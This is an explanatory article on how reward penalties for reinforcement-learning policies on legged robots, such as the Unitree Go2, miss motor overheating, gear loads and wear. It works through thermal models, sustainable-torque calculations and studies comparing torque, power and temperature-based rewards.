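# Learned legged and manipulation policies that keep their penalized limits but stress the hardware in other ways

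## What are learned robot policies penalized for, and what is left out?

A neural network trained by reinforcement learning, called a policy, controls many legged robots and some robot arms and hands. During training, the policy tries out movements in a simulator, a formula called the reward scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its scores. The reward adds points for doing the task, such as walking at a requested speed. It subtracts points, called penalties, for behavior that might harm the machine, such as high joint torque or pressing a joint against the end of its range. A robot can also stress its hardware in ways the usual penalties don't cover. Motors can overheat, gears can break under hard landings, feet can slip and parts can wear.

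In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) put 5 kg on the back of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot of about 16 kg, and commanded a learned policy to walk at 1 m/s. The robot covered 1.1 km in 19 minutes, close to the commanded pace, then stopped because the Go2 shuts down when any of its twelve motors reaches about 86 °C.

That policy's reward penalized joint power and its uneven distribution across the joints. The policy did its task but overheated a motor. Ségas and colleagues do not compare the torques with the motors' limits, so it is unclear whether every torque stayed within its limit during the run.

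### The training loop

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a walking policy for the quadruped ANYmal in under 20 minutes on one graphics card. Ségas and colleagues build on that set-up. Training starts with 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, each on a patch of terrain with a random speed and heading to follow. Fifty times per simulated second, the policy receives the robot's body velocity, the direction of gravity, the joint angles and speeds, its previous output and 108 height measurements of the ground nearby. It then outputs a target angle for each of the twelve joints.

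A proportional-derivative (PD) controller then turns each target angle into a torque:

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

The first term pulls the joint toward its target like a spring, and the second damps the motion. In *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026) run this controller 200 times a second with Kp = 40 and Kd = 1. With those values, a joint that is 0.5 radians short of its target and moving toward it at 5 radians per second receives 20 − 5 = 15 newton-meters. The policy therefore sets torque only indirectly. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) point out that a trained policy relies on this, outputting angles that the joint will not reach so that the remaining gap produces the push against the ground.

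In Rudin and colleagues' set-up the simulator advances the physics in steps of 5 milliseconds. After four of them it computes the reward and passes the new state to the policy. An episode lasts at most 20 seconds and ends early if the robot's body hits the ground. After every 24 policy steps the learning algorithm changes the network slightly, in the direction that raises the expected discounted sum

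r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is 0.99. At 50 steps a second, a reward loses half its weight if it lies 1.4 seconds ahead and more than 99% if it lies 10 seconds ahead. Hwangbo and colleagues chose a slower discount for walking, with a half-life of 5.8 seconds, which is still very short next to the minutes a motor needs to heat up. According to Ségas and colleagues, an extra 10 W of heating in a motor raises its temperature by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, although the same 10 W would in the end add roughly twenty degrees.

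When training ends, engineers freeze the network and copy it to the real robot. Rudin and colleagues sent its target angles straight to the motors, without filtering them or checking them against constraints. To prepare the policy for differences between simulated and real physics, they had varied the ground friction, added noise to the sensor readings and shoved the simulated robots at random every ten seconds during training. Such measures make a policy robust to errors in what the simulator computes, but they don't address loads that the simulator leaves out.

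### A typical reward

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a policy for the Unitree Go1, another small quadruped, with a reward of nineteen terms. Nine of them shape the gait and posture. The other ten cover the task and the hardware:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | How closely forward and sideways speed match the command | +5 |
| Turn tracking | How closely the turning rate matches the command | +5 |
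| Joint torque | Size of the torques at the joints | −0.0005 |
| Joint acceleration | How abruptly the joints change speed | −0.0002 |
| Joint velocity | How fast the joints turn | −0.015 |
| Action rate | Change in the policy's output from one step to the next | −1.5 |
| Joint position limit | Number of joints at or past the end of their range | −100 |
| Joint velocity limit | Number of joints at or above their top speed | −10 |
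| Foot slip | Speed of a foot while it touches the ground | −1 |
| Foot force | Squared force on each foot, added over the four feet | −0.00002 |

The weights are hard to compare directly because each multiplies a quantity in different units. The foot-force weight is small, but it multiplies the square of the force, so a force of 100 newtons subtracts 0.2 points and a 500-newton landing on one foot subtracts 5 points, as much as the reward for perfect speed tracking in the same step.

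Few rewards penalize this many things. Rudin and colleagues used nine terms, including penalties for torque, joint motion, changes in target angle and collisions, but none for joint limits, foot slip or foot force. They said they penalized torque to make the motion smoother and more natural. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, by contrast, added the joint-limit terms for safety and the foot-force term to lower the risk of hardware damage. A torque penalty is therefore weak evidence that a reward was designed to protect the motors.

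Each row of the table also describes only one instant or two neighboring ones. None of the rows adds up load over minutes, although heat and wear build up that way.

### Penalties, constraints, clipping and firmware

Four different mechanisms can stand behind the statement that a robot keeps its limits.

A penalty reduces the reward for a behavior but does not prevent it. If exceeding a limit adds more reward through other terms than the penalty subtracts, training favors exceeding it. In earlier training attempts by Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, the policy ran joints to their limits for single time steps, so they gave the position-limit penalty a weight of 100.

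A constraint requires a quantity to stay below a set threshold. The training algorithm handles it separately from the reward, so a policy cannot make up for a violation by walking faster. The usual formal version limits an expected total rather than the value at every moment. Some designers get part of the effect of a constraint by ending episodes early. Hwangbo and colleagues ended a simulated run, with a fixed penalty, as soon as a joint violated its limits or the body struck the ground.

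*Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a widely used training framework whose actuator model computes the PD torque and can clip it to a maximum before passing it to the physics solver. With clipping on, no simulated joint can exceed its torque limit, whatever the policy outputs. Staying within the limit is therefore a property of the simulator rather than the policy, which may still work at the limit much of the time. On the real ANYmal, Hwangbo and colleagues' fast-running policy used both the full 40 newton-meters of torque and the full joint speed of 12 radians per second. A clip can also be set higher than a motor can sustain. *Berkeley Humanoid* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists a peak torque of 81.1 newton-meters and a sustained torque of 34.2 for the largest motor unit of its two-legged robot, so a clip at the peak would allow more than twice the sustained torque.

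Firmware protection exists only on the real robot, where it acts last. One example is the thermal shutdown that stopped the Go2. Wan and colleagues describe a similar low-level protection that disrupts walking once a motor passes its temperature threshold. Ordinary training simulators lack this protection, so a simulated robot can run its motors as hard as the clip allows without losing reward for the shutdown that would follow on a real robot.

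### What simulators do not compute

The clearest gap is winding temperature, the temperature of the copper coils inside a motor. Wan and colleagues had to build a thermal model of their robot and connect it to the simulator themselves, because simulators for reinforcement learning lacked one. Liao and colleagues write in their list of limitations that training should simulate heat protection. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026), that simulator has since added a motor model with optional thermal effects, in version 3.7.0, released on April 14, 2026. Google DeepMind's accompanying technical note, *MuJoCo DC Motor Model*, describes how the model computes winding temperature if the user supplies the thermal constants. A higher temperature raises the electrical resistance and so reduces the current at a given voltage. A designer can now penalize the computed temperature, but the note lists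 among the model's omissions the way real motor drives lower their current limit as the windings approach their maximum temperature.

Rewards leave out the load on gear teeth because the simulator usually doesn't compute it. Simulators for robot learning mostly treat a robot as rigid links joined by ideal hinges, and they reduce the gearbox to a few numbers at the joint, such as added inertia and friction. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists backlash, the small free play between gears, among the properties of real joints that simulated joints often lack, and *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) makes the same observation about robot hands. Isaac Lab's contact sensor does report the net normal force on a body, such as a foot, so a designer can penalize hard landings. But that force doesn't show how the shock travels through the leg to the gears.

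Slip distance can be computed from data already in the simulator by adding up each foot's speed over the time it touches the ground. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz penalize the speed. The reward for Wan and colleagues' ordinary walking policy has no slip term, even though the simulator could supply one. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators simplify friction and contact to keep computation fast, so the computed slip may not match slip on a real robot.

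Accumulated wear is missing from both the penalties and the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear and tear, and the resulting changes in stiffness, backlash and vibration, among the effects that simulators do not typically capture. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) states that most static simulation models neglect how wear alters friction and compliance. Training in episodes makes this worse, because every reset restores an undamaged robot. Hwangbo and colleagues reported that their policies kept working on the real ANYmal through more than three months of heavy use, which suggests that the policies tolerated wear but does not show how much of it they caused.

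Even when a number is available, turning it into a good reward term takes work. Hwangbo and colleagues spent about a week on a policy that gets the robot up after a fall, largely because hazards such as high impacts and fast-swinging legs were hard to express in a cost function. Getting the robot to stand up was no harder than their other tasks, but they had to revise the cost several times before it did so safely.

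### Three degrees of omission

A load on the hardware can escape the reward to three different degrees, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

The reward may have no term that responds to the load on the hardware. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a baseline policy without their new temperature term. Its reward penalized joint acceleration, abrupt changes of output and poor posture, but not torque, power or heat. With 3 kg on its back and a command of 1 m/s, a Unitree A1 running this policy stopped after about 7 minutes because its front-left knee motor overheated. Wan and colleagues used nearly the same reward on the same type of robot and payload, over several terrains, and saw overheating after about 5 minutes. Neither baseline had a torque penalty, so these results don't show whether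 one would have prevented the overheating.

In other cases the reward penalizes a proxy for the load, a related quantity that does not always rise and fall with it. The Go2 baseline from the start of this section has penalties on joint power and power distribution, which Ségas and colleagues describe as proxies for heat. Mechanical power is torque times speed, so a bent knee that holds up the body while barely moving delivers almost no power, yet its motor needs a large torque and the current to produce it. The baseline walked in a crouch. When Ségas and colleagues replaced the proxies with a term for predicted motor temperature, the robot walked upright on straighter legs, which need less torque from the knee motors.

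Finally, a term may measure the load but carry too little weight to change the behavior. Rudin and colleagues' torque penalty multiplies the squared torques by 0.00002, on a scale where perfect speed tracking earns 1. A single joint at 40 newton-meters then incurs a penalty of 0.032, about 3% of the tracking reward. The obvious fix is to raise the weight, but there is a limit. Hwangbo and colleagues observed that low penalties on torque and velocity give unnatural motion, while high ones give a robot that stands still, because standing already scores well when every movement is heavily penalized. They got around this by starting with small penalties and increasing them during training. Ségas and colleagues looked for the limit by adding a squared-torque penalty to their baseline, and found that 0.0003 was the largest weight at which the policies still learned to walk on all terrains. Squared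 torque is itself a proxy for temperature, so the same term can be both indirect and too weak.

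## How can a motor overheat while its torque stays within the limit?

A torque limit applies at each instant, but a motor's temperature depends on how hard the motor has worked over the past half hour or more and how fast it loses heat. A policy can therefore stay below the torque limit throughout a walk and still drive a motor into thermal shutdown.

### Heat in a single motor

Most of the heat comes from the current in the motor's copper windings, an effect known as Joule heating. The heating power equals the current squared times the winding resistance. Torque is roughly proportional to current, so twice the torque means four times the heat. Qian and colleagues describe a single motor with this equation:

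heat capacity × rate of temperature rise = current² × winding resistance − (motor temperature − air temperature) / thermal resistance

Heat capacity is the energy needed to warm the motor by one degree. Thermal resistance is the temperature difference needed to move one watt of heat out of it. A cold motor keeps nearly all the heat it generates. As it warms, more heat flows out, until the outflow matches the heating and the temperature levels off. Heat capacity times thermal resistance gives the time constant, the time the motor takes to complete 63% of its temperature rise under constant heating.

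A motor's sustainable torque is the largest constant torque at which its temperature levels off without passing the limit. *RAIPAL* (2026) calculates this torque for the joints of a humanoid arm. The arm's designers ran a constant current through each joint in a 20 °C room to determine its heat capacity and thermal resistance. They then divided the permitted temperature rise, up to 80 °C, by the thermal resistance to get the heat, in watts, that the joint can shed indefinitely. A model of the motor's losses converts that heat into a torque.

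Torque in a walking robot changes many times a second, much faster than the motor's temperature, so the average of the squared torque determines the heating. The square root of that average is the root-mean-square (RMS) torque, which Qian and colleagues use as the heat input to their thermal model. A joint that produces 9 newton-meters for a quarter of each stride and nothing for the rest has an average torque of 2.25 newton-meters. Its RMS torque is 4.5 newton-meters, so its motor generates four times as much heat as it would at a constant 2.25.

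Rainbow Robotics' *Specification* for a quadruped lists a maximum knee torque of 140 newton-meters and a nominal torque of 50. Nominal torque is usually the level a motor can hold continuously. At the maximum, the knee's windings produce nearly eight times as much heat as at the nominal torque.

*The Open Ant* (2026) reports a small legged robot whose ordinary working load is above its motors' nominal torque but within their torque limit. The lighter of its two versions weighs 0.98 kg. With two legs on the ground, each bent 45° from the vertical, a knee needs about 0.54 newton-meters to carry its share of the weight, while the motor's nominal torque is 0.28 newton-meters. The robot overheats when it walks. Even if each leg bears the load only half the time, the RMS torque is about 0.38 newton-meters. The torque is proportional to the sine of the leg angle, so at 20° from the vertical the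 knee would need 0.26 newton-meters, just inside the rating.

Lowering the torque limit to the level the motor can sustain would prevent most overheating, but it would also remove the short bursts of torque that a legged robot needs to keep its balance. According to Ségas and colleagues, engineers have used torque caps and similar controls mostly on fixed or slow-moving machines, where a cap does not cause a fall.

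A fixed torque limit does not guarantee that a motor stays below a given temperature, as Kawaharazuka, Hiraoka and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimation and Control of Motor Core Temperature with Online Learning*. They work on a humanoid whose motors pull wires that act like muscles. When they put the same load on a new motor and on one used for more than half a year, the housing temperatures differed by about 15 °C after 90 seconds. The surrounding air also warms in parts of the body that trap heat.

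Their model splits the motor into a core, which contains the windings, and a housing, where the temperature sensor sits. For one of their motors, the core's temperature responds to a change in current with a time constant of about 2.5 seconds, compared with about five minutes for the housing. At a steady 10 W of heating, the core settles 12 degrees above the housing. The windings may therefore be too hot even when the sensor reading is safe, especially just after a burst of high torque.

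### Twelve motors that share heat

A quadruped's motors sit close together, so they heat one another. Qian and colleagues found the single-motor equation inadequate for this reason and used a network in which heat also flows between motors.

Ségas and colleagues built such a network for the Go2, and later turned it into a training reward. It has thirteen nodes, one for each motor and one for the body. Each motor node follows the same balance:

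heat capacity × rate of temperature rise = Joule heat + friction heat + idle heat − flow to the air − flow to neighboring motors − flow to the body

Each heat flow equals a temperature difference times a conductance, the number of watts that pass per degree of difference. Friction heat grows with joint speed. The motor unit also gives off idle heat whenever it is switched on. Walking stirs the air, which raises the conductance to it. At 1 m/s, this conductance is 50% higher than at rest for the front legs but only about 35% higher for the rear legs, which move in the wake of the front ones.

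Among the motors, heat flows most easily between the calf motor, which bends the knee, and the thigh motor beside it. The thermal conductance between them is 0.335 W per degree, compared with 0.18 from either motor to still air. A hot calf motor can therefore lose more heat to a cool thigh motor than to the room, but it loses less heat this way as the thigh motor warms.

Temperature readings alone cannot determine the network's 22 parameters, because doubling every heat capacity, conductance and heat source leaves the predicted temperatures unchanged. Ségas and colleagues set the scale of the parameters by measuring electrical power first. Apart from idle power, the power the robot draws from its battery becomes either Joule heat or mechanical power at the joints, and they counted friction as part of the mechanical power.

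The robot's idle power, measured with the motors in a passive damping mode, was 43.9 W. The Joule heating coefficient, 0.494 W/(N·m)², came from fifteen segments of standing and walking. From the same measurements, winding resistance was estimated to rise by 0.35 ± 0.11% per degree. The value adopted was 0.393%, the known value for copper, which falls within that range.

The other 19 parameters came from the temperature curves of two runs of more than four hours each, on one robot under Unitree's own controller. The robot walked at 0.4 to 1.3 m/s, stood with its legs splayed, carried 5 kg off-center and rested. Each condition helped separate one effect from another; standing with splayed legs, for instance, loads mainly the hip motors. Ségas and colleagues screened 1,129 variants of the network to decide which heat paths to include.

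Ségas and colleagues then compared the model's predictions with 21 other runs, which covered about 39 hours, two robots, learned and factory gaits, and payloads of up to 10 kg. Ten of these runs ended in thermal shutdown. The average error was below 1 °C. They had used nine of the runs to choose the network's structure. On the other twelve, which are a fairer test, the error was 0.97 °C across all motors and 0.85 °C for the hottest one. All the runs took place indoors, away from wind and direct sun, so the accuracy outdoors is unknown.

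Ségas and colleagues also removed parts of the model, choosing the best remaining structure each time. Removing the heat path between the calf and thigh motors raised the error for the hottest motor on the twelve test runs from 0.85 to 6.68 °C, and removing the heat from joint speed raised it to 1.56 °C. A torque limit covers neither effect, because the first depends on the neighboring motor's temperature and the second on joint speed.

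Leaving the electrical measurements out of the fit barely changed the temperature error for the hottest motor, which was 0.98 °C without them. But the estimated idle power was then 18 W instead of the measured 44 W. The fit matched the temperatures with the wrong physical constants, so it is harder to trust under conditions unlike those of the recorded runs.

### A worked example: the front hip motor

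The published constants let us estimate the torque that one of the Go2's front hip motors, which swing the legs sideways, can sustain. If the robot stands still in a 25 °C room, and its body and the neighboring thigh motor stay at room temperature, the hip motor loses 0.233 W of heat for each degree it is above room temperature, with 0.079 W going to the air, 0.040 W to the thigh motor and 0.114 W to the body.

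At the shutdown temperature of 86 °C, the motor is 61 degrees warmer than everything around it:

heat leaving the motor = 0.233 × 61 ≈ 14.2 W

Idle heat accounts for 1.9 W of that, which leaves 12.3 W for Joule heating. The windings' resistance is 24% higher at 86 °C than at 25 °C, so each newton-meter squared now produces 0.494 × 1.24 ≈ 0.612 W:

sustainable torque = √(12.3 / 0.612) ≈ 4.5 newton-meters

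The motor's heat capacity is 421 joules per degree. Dividing it by 0.233 watts per degree gives a time constant of about 1,800 seconds, or 30 minutes. At 4.5 newton-meters, the rising resistance increases the time constant to about 36 minutes.

Unitree does not give a separate peak torque for the hip, but its published figures allow an estimate. Unitree's product page for the Go2, *New Creature of Embodied AI*, lists a peak of about 45 newton-meters, which, according to a footnote, applies only to the largest joint motor. The calf joint has an extra gear stage with a ratio of about 1.917. If the motors are otherwise alike, a hip without that stage peaks at about 23.5 newton-meters.

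Unitree's *Bionic Robot Joint Motor* supports that estimate. It describes a motor that the company sells separately, with a maximum torque of 23.7 newton-meters and a gear ratio of 6.33. Simplexity's *Unitree Go2 Motor Teardown* describes a motor of almost the same size from a Go2 joint, with a gear ratio of 6.22.

The hip's peak torque is therefore about five times its sustainable torque. The same equation shows what happens in between, if the motor starts at room temperature and holds a constant torque:

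| Torque (newton-meters) | Joule heat at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 W | Levels off at about 54 °C |
| 4.5 | 10 W | Levels off at about 86 °C |
| 6 | 18 W | Reaches 86 °C in about 30 minutes |
| 12 | 71 W | Reaches 86 °C in about 6 minutes |
| 23.5 | 273 W | Reaches 86 °C in about 1.4 minutes |

At 12 newton-meters, the motor is at half its peak torque, so a limit set at the peak would have no effect. But above about 11 newton-meters, the motor's temperature would keep rising, because each degree of warming increases Joule heating more than it increases heat loss.

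The example overestimates the sustainable torque in one respect, because the neighboring parts of a working robot warm up too. With the thigh motor at 70 °C and the body at 35 °C, the hip's sustainable torque drops to about 3.9 newton-meters. Walking adds friction heat but also improves the airflow. The bottom row of the table is the least certain, because the model assumes a single temperature for the whole motor. At 273 W the windings would run far hotter than the housing and could be damaged before the sensor reached 86 °C.

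Heat also lowers the torque a motor can produce at speed. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) describes a robot that ran faster than 10 m/s for 86 seconds with its main motors close to their torque and speed limits. As the motors warmed, their winding resistance rose and each ampere produced less torque, but the gait still needed the same torque. A limit measured on a cold motor can therefore be too high once the motor heats up. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that training and evaluation account for a motor's heating over time, as well as its torque and speed limits.

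### Why the hottest motor decides

One overheated motor is enough to stop the Go2, even if the other eleven are cool. If all twelve behaved like the hip motor in the example and each held 3 newton-meters, they would all level off at about 54 °C. If one motor instead held 6 newton-meters and the others 2.56, the total Joule heat at the start would be the same, but the robot would shut down after half an hour, while the other motors were still below 50 °C. Neither an average over the motors nor the robot's total power consumption would reveal the problem.

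Small changes in posture can produce this kind of imbalance. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) investigated overheating in the hips of a Go2 with wheels on its legs. Under the manufacturer's controller, the legs gradually spread outward as the robot drove straight ahead, and the hip torque rose. The legs moved back only when the robot lifted its feet to turn. Under a learned policy, the hips periodically returned to their original angles, and the torque did not keep climbing. Matsuzawa and colleagues could not determine exactly why the hips overheated because the manufacturer's controller is not public, but the buildup of torque on every straight stretch is a plausible cause.

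### What cooling hardware buys

Better cooling raises a motor's sustainable torque by increasing the thermal conductance between the motor and its surroundings. Because heat grows with the square of torque, the sustainable torque rises by a smaller factor than the conductance. Doubling the sustainable torque of the hip motor in the example would require about 3.6 times the conductance.

Liquid cooling can achieve gains of that size. In *Control of A High Performance Bipedal Robot using Viscoelastic Liquid Cooled Actuators* (2019), it raised the maximum continuous current of the motors in DRACO, a two-legged robot, by a factor of 2.5, which corresponds to about six times as much Joule heat. *Investigations of a Robotic Testbed with Viscoelastic Liquid Cooled Actuators* (2017) reports that the motors on an earlier test rig held a large load for a long time with the cooling on, but quickly exceeded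 their safe temperature with it off.

The best-known recent example of liquid cooling is Lightning, a humanoid made by the Chinese phone company Honor. It ran the Beijing half-marathon on April 19, 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. Scientific American (2026) reports that circulating liquid cooled its motors. According to AMDT Lab's *Development of Integrated Liquid Cooling Joint Actuators for Humaniod Robot Applications*, Tiangong, another robot in the race, used similar technology. No uncooled Lightning ran for comparison, so the finishing time does not show how much the cooling contributed.

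Ségas and colleagues list added mass, power draw and cost as drawbacks of active cooling. *AthenaZero* (2026) defers active cooling for its two-armed robot and relies on software that intervenes when a motor exceeds 80 °C. As a result, the robot cannot hold more than 2 kg at full reach for long.

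## Do penalties on torque or energy keep the motors cool?

Penalizing torque or energy more heavily often lowers the motors' total heat, but the hottest motor can get hotter even as the total falls. This matters because a robot like the Go2 stops when its hottest motor reaches the temperature limit.

### Four kinds of penalty

Rewards penalize a robot's effort in four main ways. In the formulas below, τ is a joint's torque, ω is its speed, and each sum is over all joints.

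| Penalty on | Typical formula | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Torque-limit violations | Σ max(0, abs(τ) − limit) | Every torque is within its limit |
| Squared torque | Σ τ² | No motor produces torque |
| Power or energy | Σ abs(τ × ω) | No joint turns under torque |
| Imbalance | Variance of τ × ω across the motors | All motors deliver the same power |

Some penalties stay at zero even while a motor overheats. The Go2's front hip motor overheats in about 6 minutes if it holds 12 newton-meters without moving. That torque is only half the motor's estimated peak, so a penalty on limit violations is zero. The power penalty is also zero because the joint isn't turning. If the whole robot stands still, every motor delivers zero power, so the imbalance penalty is zero too and only the squared-torque penalty is positive.

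*Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) describes a reward that penalizes both power and squared torque. It labels the squared-torque term "stationary power", which fits because the term penalizes the effort of holding a load in place.

Power penalties also differ in how they treat braking. When a joint slows a moving leg, its torque and speed point in opposite directions, so its mechanical power is negative. The stair-climbing reward sums the signed values, so a knee that absorbs 30 W cancels a hip that delivers 30 W, although both motors heat up. The reward in *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface* (2026) counts negative power as zero. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) sums its energy term over 29 joints and gives it a weight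 of 0.00002, so 500 W of mechanical power subtracts only 0.01 points.

None of these power terms includes the heat from holding a load. The lunar researchers calculated the winding losses, which grow with the square of torque, only when they analyzed the finished gait. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does include this heat in its penalty, which sums Joule heating and friction losses over the joints.

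*DreamWaQ* (2023) presents a method for training quadrupeds to walk without cameras. According to the paper, a penalty on total power ignores how that power is divided among the motors, so some may overheat sooner than others. The method therefore adds a power-distribution penalty, which grows with the variance of power across the motors.

The DreamWaQ experiments don't show whether this penalty works. All the policies in the comparison had the same reward, and the tests measured speed tracking and robustness, not temperature. A Unitree A1 trained with the method climbed a 465 m hill course in 10 minutes, but its motors heated quickly in the summer weather. The operators had to command a slow pace to reduce the torque, and the front-leg motors were the most likely to overheat.

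### Why totals and variances can mislead

Suppose two of the Go2's hip motors each hold 4 newton-meters, just under the 4.5 that each can sustain in the earlier example. Their squared torques add up to 32. If the gait changes so that one motor holds 5 newton-meters and the other holds 1, the penalty drops by almost a fifth, to 26, but the first motor is now above its sustainable torque and will eventually shut down if it keeps holding it. A cap on total energy, which some designers impose, has the same weakness.

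An imbalance penalty would discourage that change, but a policy can also lower the penalty by raising the smaller torque. If the motor at 1 newton-meter goes up to 5 as well, the imbalance disappears and both motors overheat. Ségas and colleagues say they don't penalize the variance of predicted temperatures because a policy can lower it by heating the cool joints.

Designers can combine the two penalties, so that the one on the total discourages heating the cool joints. The result depends on the weights and on whether the penalties measure heat. The power penalties that led to the Go2 baseline's crouch did not measure it.

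Even under equal loads, the motors would reach different temperatures because they differ in gearing and cooling. The Go2's calf joint has an extra gear stage, so for the same joint torque its motor generates only about 27% as much Joule heat as the hip motor. The hip motor also passes less than half as much heat to the air for each degree of warming. A plain sum of squared joint torques counts the two joints equally, so where a gait can shift torque from the calf to the hip, the sum makes that shift look better than it is.

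### A comparison in simulation

Ségas and colleagues compared torque and power penalties with a temperature-based reward. Their baseline policy was a re-implementation of DreamWaQ, with penalties on joint power and power distribution. They also retrained the baseline with the strongest workable squared-torque penalty for a stronger comparison. The temperature-based reward penalized the steady-state temperatures predicted by their thermal network, with most of the weight on the hottest motors.

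The simulated Go2 walked on flat ground at a commanded 1 m/s for 40 seconds. Ségas and colleagues discarded the first five seconds and used the torques and joint speeds from the remaining 35 seconds to predict the temperature at which each motor would level off in a 30 °C room. They repeated this for payloads from 0 to 5 kg, with five training runs per method and five saved versions of the policy from each run.

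Without a payload, the baseline's hottest motor would settle at 91 ± 8 °C, already above the shutdown temperature of about 86 °C. With 5 kg, the methods compared as follows:

| Training reward | Hottest predicted steady-state temperature with 5 kg |
|---|---|
| Baseline with power and power-distribution penalties | 131 °C |
| Baseline plus squared-torque penalty | 80 °C |
| Temperature-based reward, weight 0.2 | 72 °C |
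| Temperature-based reward, weight 0.3 | 67 °C |

A real robot would shut down long before it reached 131 °C, so that figure indicates how far the gait exceeds what the motors can sustain. With a 5 kg payload, the predicted temperature rise above the room grew by 66%, roughly as expected from the physics of heating. The payload adds 31% to the robot's weight, which raises squared torque by about 71% if torque grows in proportion to weight.

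The squared-torque penalty lowered the predicted temperature by about 50 degrees and brought the hottest motor below the shutdown temperature. Ségas and colleagues report that strengthening the joint-power or power-distribution penalty instead worked less well, but they give no figures.

However, the remaining margin of 6 degrees is small. When the policy trained with a temperature weight of 0.2 carried 5 kg on the real robot, the temperature predicted from its measured torques and speeds was 4.6 degrees higher than in simulation. The same gap would put the squared-torque policy at about 85 °C. Ségas and colleagues did not include that policy in their endurance tests on the robot, so its real margin is unknown.

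The 8-degree advantage of the temperature-based reward at a weight of 0.2 may not come entirely from measuring temperature. When Ségas and colleagues added this reward, they removed three other terms: joint power, power distribution and a penalty on deviations from a set body height. The squared-torque policy kept all three. The height penalty may have prevented that policy from straightening its legs, which is how the temperature-trained policy reduced the load on its knees. They also scored every policy with the thermal model that the temperature-based reward uses, although that model had proved accurate on real robots. At a weight of 0.1, the temperature-based reward did not beat the squared-torque penalty.

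Both approaches made the robot slightly worse at following speed commands on stairs. At a weight of 0.2, the temperature-based reward increased the speed error by 18 to 19%, or about 0.02 to 0.03 m/s at a commanded 0.8 m/s. The squared-torque penalty caused similar increases, with much more variation between policies on open stairs. Ségas and colleagues suggest that lowering torque in general causes the loss. With every method, at least 99.7% of the simulated robots got through the terrain tests without flipping over or hitting their bodies on the ground.

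A single torque weight is also hard to choose for a robot that moves at many speeds. *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2023) notes that penalties on joint torque and speed grow as the robot runs faster. A weight that has little effect at a walk may therefore discourage running.

### A robot that ran cooler with more total torque

Matsuzawa and colleagues found a case where the hottest motor cooled while the total load went up. They were preparing their wheeled Go2-W for the Tsukuba Challenge 2025, a navigation event in Japan with a course of about 2.8 km. In two October trials with the manufacturer's controller, the robot overheated and stopped after 36 and 26 minutes. The rear-left hip motor heated fastest both times.

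Matsuzawa and colleagues first trained a policy for rough terrain, with a reward that penalized torque-limit violations, joint positions near the end of their range, foot slip and unequal torque between the legs. The robot could climb a 24 cm step, but on flat ground it almost always rolled on all four wheels. Load and heat built up in certain joints, much as they had under the manufacturer's controller. Matsuzawa and colleagues give no temperatures for this policy and do not report whether its torques stayed within the limits. They judged it unsuitable for long runs and kept it for stairs.

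They suspected that constant rolling caused the outward leg spread described earlier. The wheels touch the ground slightly outside the hips, so the robot's weight pushes the legs apart. The wheels can't steer, and friction stops them from sliding back inward until the foot lifts.

Matsuzawa and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy for flat ground and encouraged it to step. They dropped the penalties for torque-limit violations and foot slip, tripled the penalty for unequal leg torque, and multiplied the penalty for abrupt changes in the policy's output by five. With the resulting policy, the robot drives on its wheels while lifting its legs alternately, in a cycle of about half a second. Each wheel is on the ground about 60% of the time.

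To compare heating, they drove the robot outdoors on flat ground at a commanded 1 m/s, in air of about 28 °C. Under the manufacturer's controller, the hottest motor reached 84 °C after 34 minutes and the robot shut down. Under the flat-terrain policy, the hottest motor leveled off at around 60 °C, and the robot kept going for 51 minutes without a shutdown. The average squared torque per motor, in (newton-meters)², shows how the load moved:

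| Joint group | Manufacturer's controller | Flat-terrain policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hip | 20.5 | 7.8 |
| Thigh | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| Calf, converted to torque at the motor | 16.7 | 19.7 |
| Wheel | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Total | 40.3 | 46.3 |

The hip load fell by about 60%, while the total rose by about 15%. A penalty on total squared torque would therefore have favored the gait that overheated.

The hip figures agree well with the earlier estimate for the ordinary Go2. A mean squared torque of 20.5 corresponds to an RMS torque of 4.5 newton-meters, which is at the estimated sustainable level, and 7.8 corresponds to 2.8 newton-meters, well below it. The match is approximate because the Go2-W is heavier and the figures average over four hips.

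Under the flat-terrain policy, the thigh motors worked nearly as hard as the hip motors had under the manufacturer's controller, but all the leg motors stayed between about 42 and 62 °C. Matsuzawa and colleagues attribute this to cooling, since the hip motors sit inside the body while outside air reaches the other motors directly. The policy helped by moving load to joints that lose heat more easily.

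The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any single penalty. Besides changing the reward, Matsuzawa and colleagues gave the flat-terrain policy easier training terrain, higher simulated friction and a longer record of past sensor readings. They also compared its heating with that of the manufacturer's controller, not the rough-terrain policy. The result shows that a policy trained without a torque-limit penalty can keep the motors cool, but not that removing the penalty helped.

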